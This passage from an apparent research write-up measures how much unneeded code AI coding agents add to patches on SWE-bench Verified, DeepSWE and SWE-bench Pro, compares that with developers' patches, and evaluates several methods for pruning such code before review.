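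To correct for such gaps, the team also ran the scripts on the developer's version of the program. Under this stronger check, a block that the tests don't need still counts as needed if the program behaves like the developer's version with the block and differently without it. The gap between agents and developers then reverses:

| What makes a block needed | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
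| A task test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| A test fails, or the program no longer behaves like the developer's | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| A test fails, or the program behaves differently in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The second row favours developers because it compares every patch with the developer's own. Any block of the developer's patch that changes behaviour counts as needed, but an agent's block counts as needed only if it produces the developer's behaviour. If an agent's fix for `page_number` handles `None` in a separate block, that block counts as unneeded under the stronger check, although some maintainers might like it.

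Such additions are common. The team checked 3,559 unneeded agent blocks and found that 89% changed behaviour. In 45% of all the blocks checked, the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch without the block, which suggests that the agent added something nobody requested. In another 36%, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably did something useful that the tests missed. The 45% result fits the PatchDiff sample, in which additions were more common than omissions.

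The third row counts every change of behaviour as needed, which is too generous to both agents and developers, and agents are again slightly ahead. So whether agents write more unneeded code than developers depends on how one counts behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. The differences between models are easier to trust, at least for the Gemini Flash models, which are also below the developers when larger blocks are given more weight and when the comparison covers only tasks that every model solved.

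### DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro

DeepSWE's tasks are larger and mostly ask for new features, so a patch has about six times as many blocks. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits there, and tests only 26%. Agents and reference solutions are again close:

| Benchmark | Agents | Reference patches |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 18 models | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE, 18 models | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.609 | 0.499 |
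| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.597 | 0.481 |

On SWE-bench Pro, an average of only about half of the code blocks in a developer's patch are needed to pass the tests, so the reference patch is a poor guide to the smallest solution. Either these patches contain a lot of extra work or the tests cover little of what they do, and probably both.

On DeepSWE, models that solve more tasks also leave more unneeded code (Spearman correlation −0.59), while on Verified there is no clear relationship (−0.10). Strong models may overdo large tasks, or the correlation may come from gaps in DeepSWE's tests. Yao and colleagues found that these tests miss many requirements, and an agent that meets an untested requirement gets a lower necessity precision than one that skips it. Goel and colleagues did not run the behaviour scripts on DeepSWE, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

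### Removing the unneeded code

A tool that removed extra code before review would save maintainers some reading. It can't use the task tests to decide what to remove, because on a real job they don't exist yet. The team tried three other methods on Verified and used the stronger check to decide which removals were right:

| Method | Patches covered | Unneeded code blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still pass |
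|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's own tests first pass | 3,031 | very few | not reported | 97.3% |
| Ask a model to justify each change and drop the rest | 6,345 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% of those retested |
| Remove each block that the agent's tests and the project's old tests don't need | 2,495 | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early barely changes the code, because most of the unneeded blocks are already there when the agent's tests first pass. Asking for a justification is fairly safe but misses almost two thirds of the unneeded blocks.

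Pruning with tests finds most unrequested changes, but more than half of the code it removes is needed. The share of patches that still pass after pruning, 89.1%, overstates how safe the method is. Pruning never removes a patch's last code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches have only one, so it could damage only the other 1,027. About 270 of those, roughly a quarter, stopped passing. Most of the mistakes involve code for behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's old tests cover.

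RECAP rewrites the whole patch instead of deleting blocks. Patches from four systems averaged 242% more changed lines than the developers' patches, and RECAP's trained model reduced that to 4% more. The total number of resolved tasks rose slightly because 121 patches that had failed now passed, but 93 of the 1,300 that had passed (7%) now failed. Simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches reduced the number of tasks each system resolved by 29 to 44.

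Luo and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to check whether the shortened patches still worked. These tests also still pass when any one of the 434 "unneeded" blocks is removed from a developer's patch, so some of the shortened patches may have lost behaviour that users need. This is more likely because the shortened patches added about 40% fewer lines, net of deletions, than the developers' patches.

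Nobody has asked people whether they would remove the blocks these methods flag. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label but have no human labels yet. For now, it seems safer to show a reviewer the flagged blocks than to delete them automatically.
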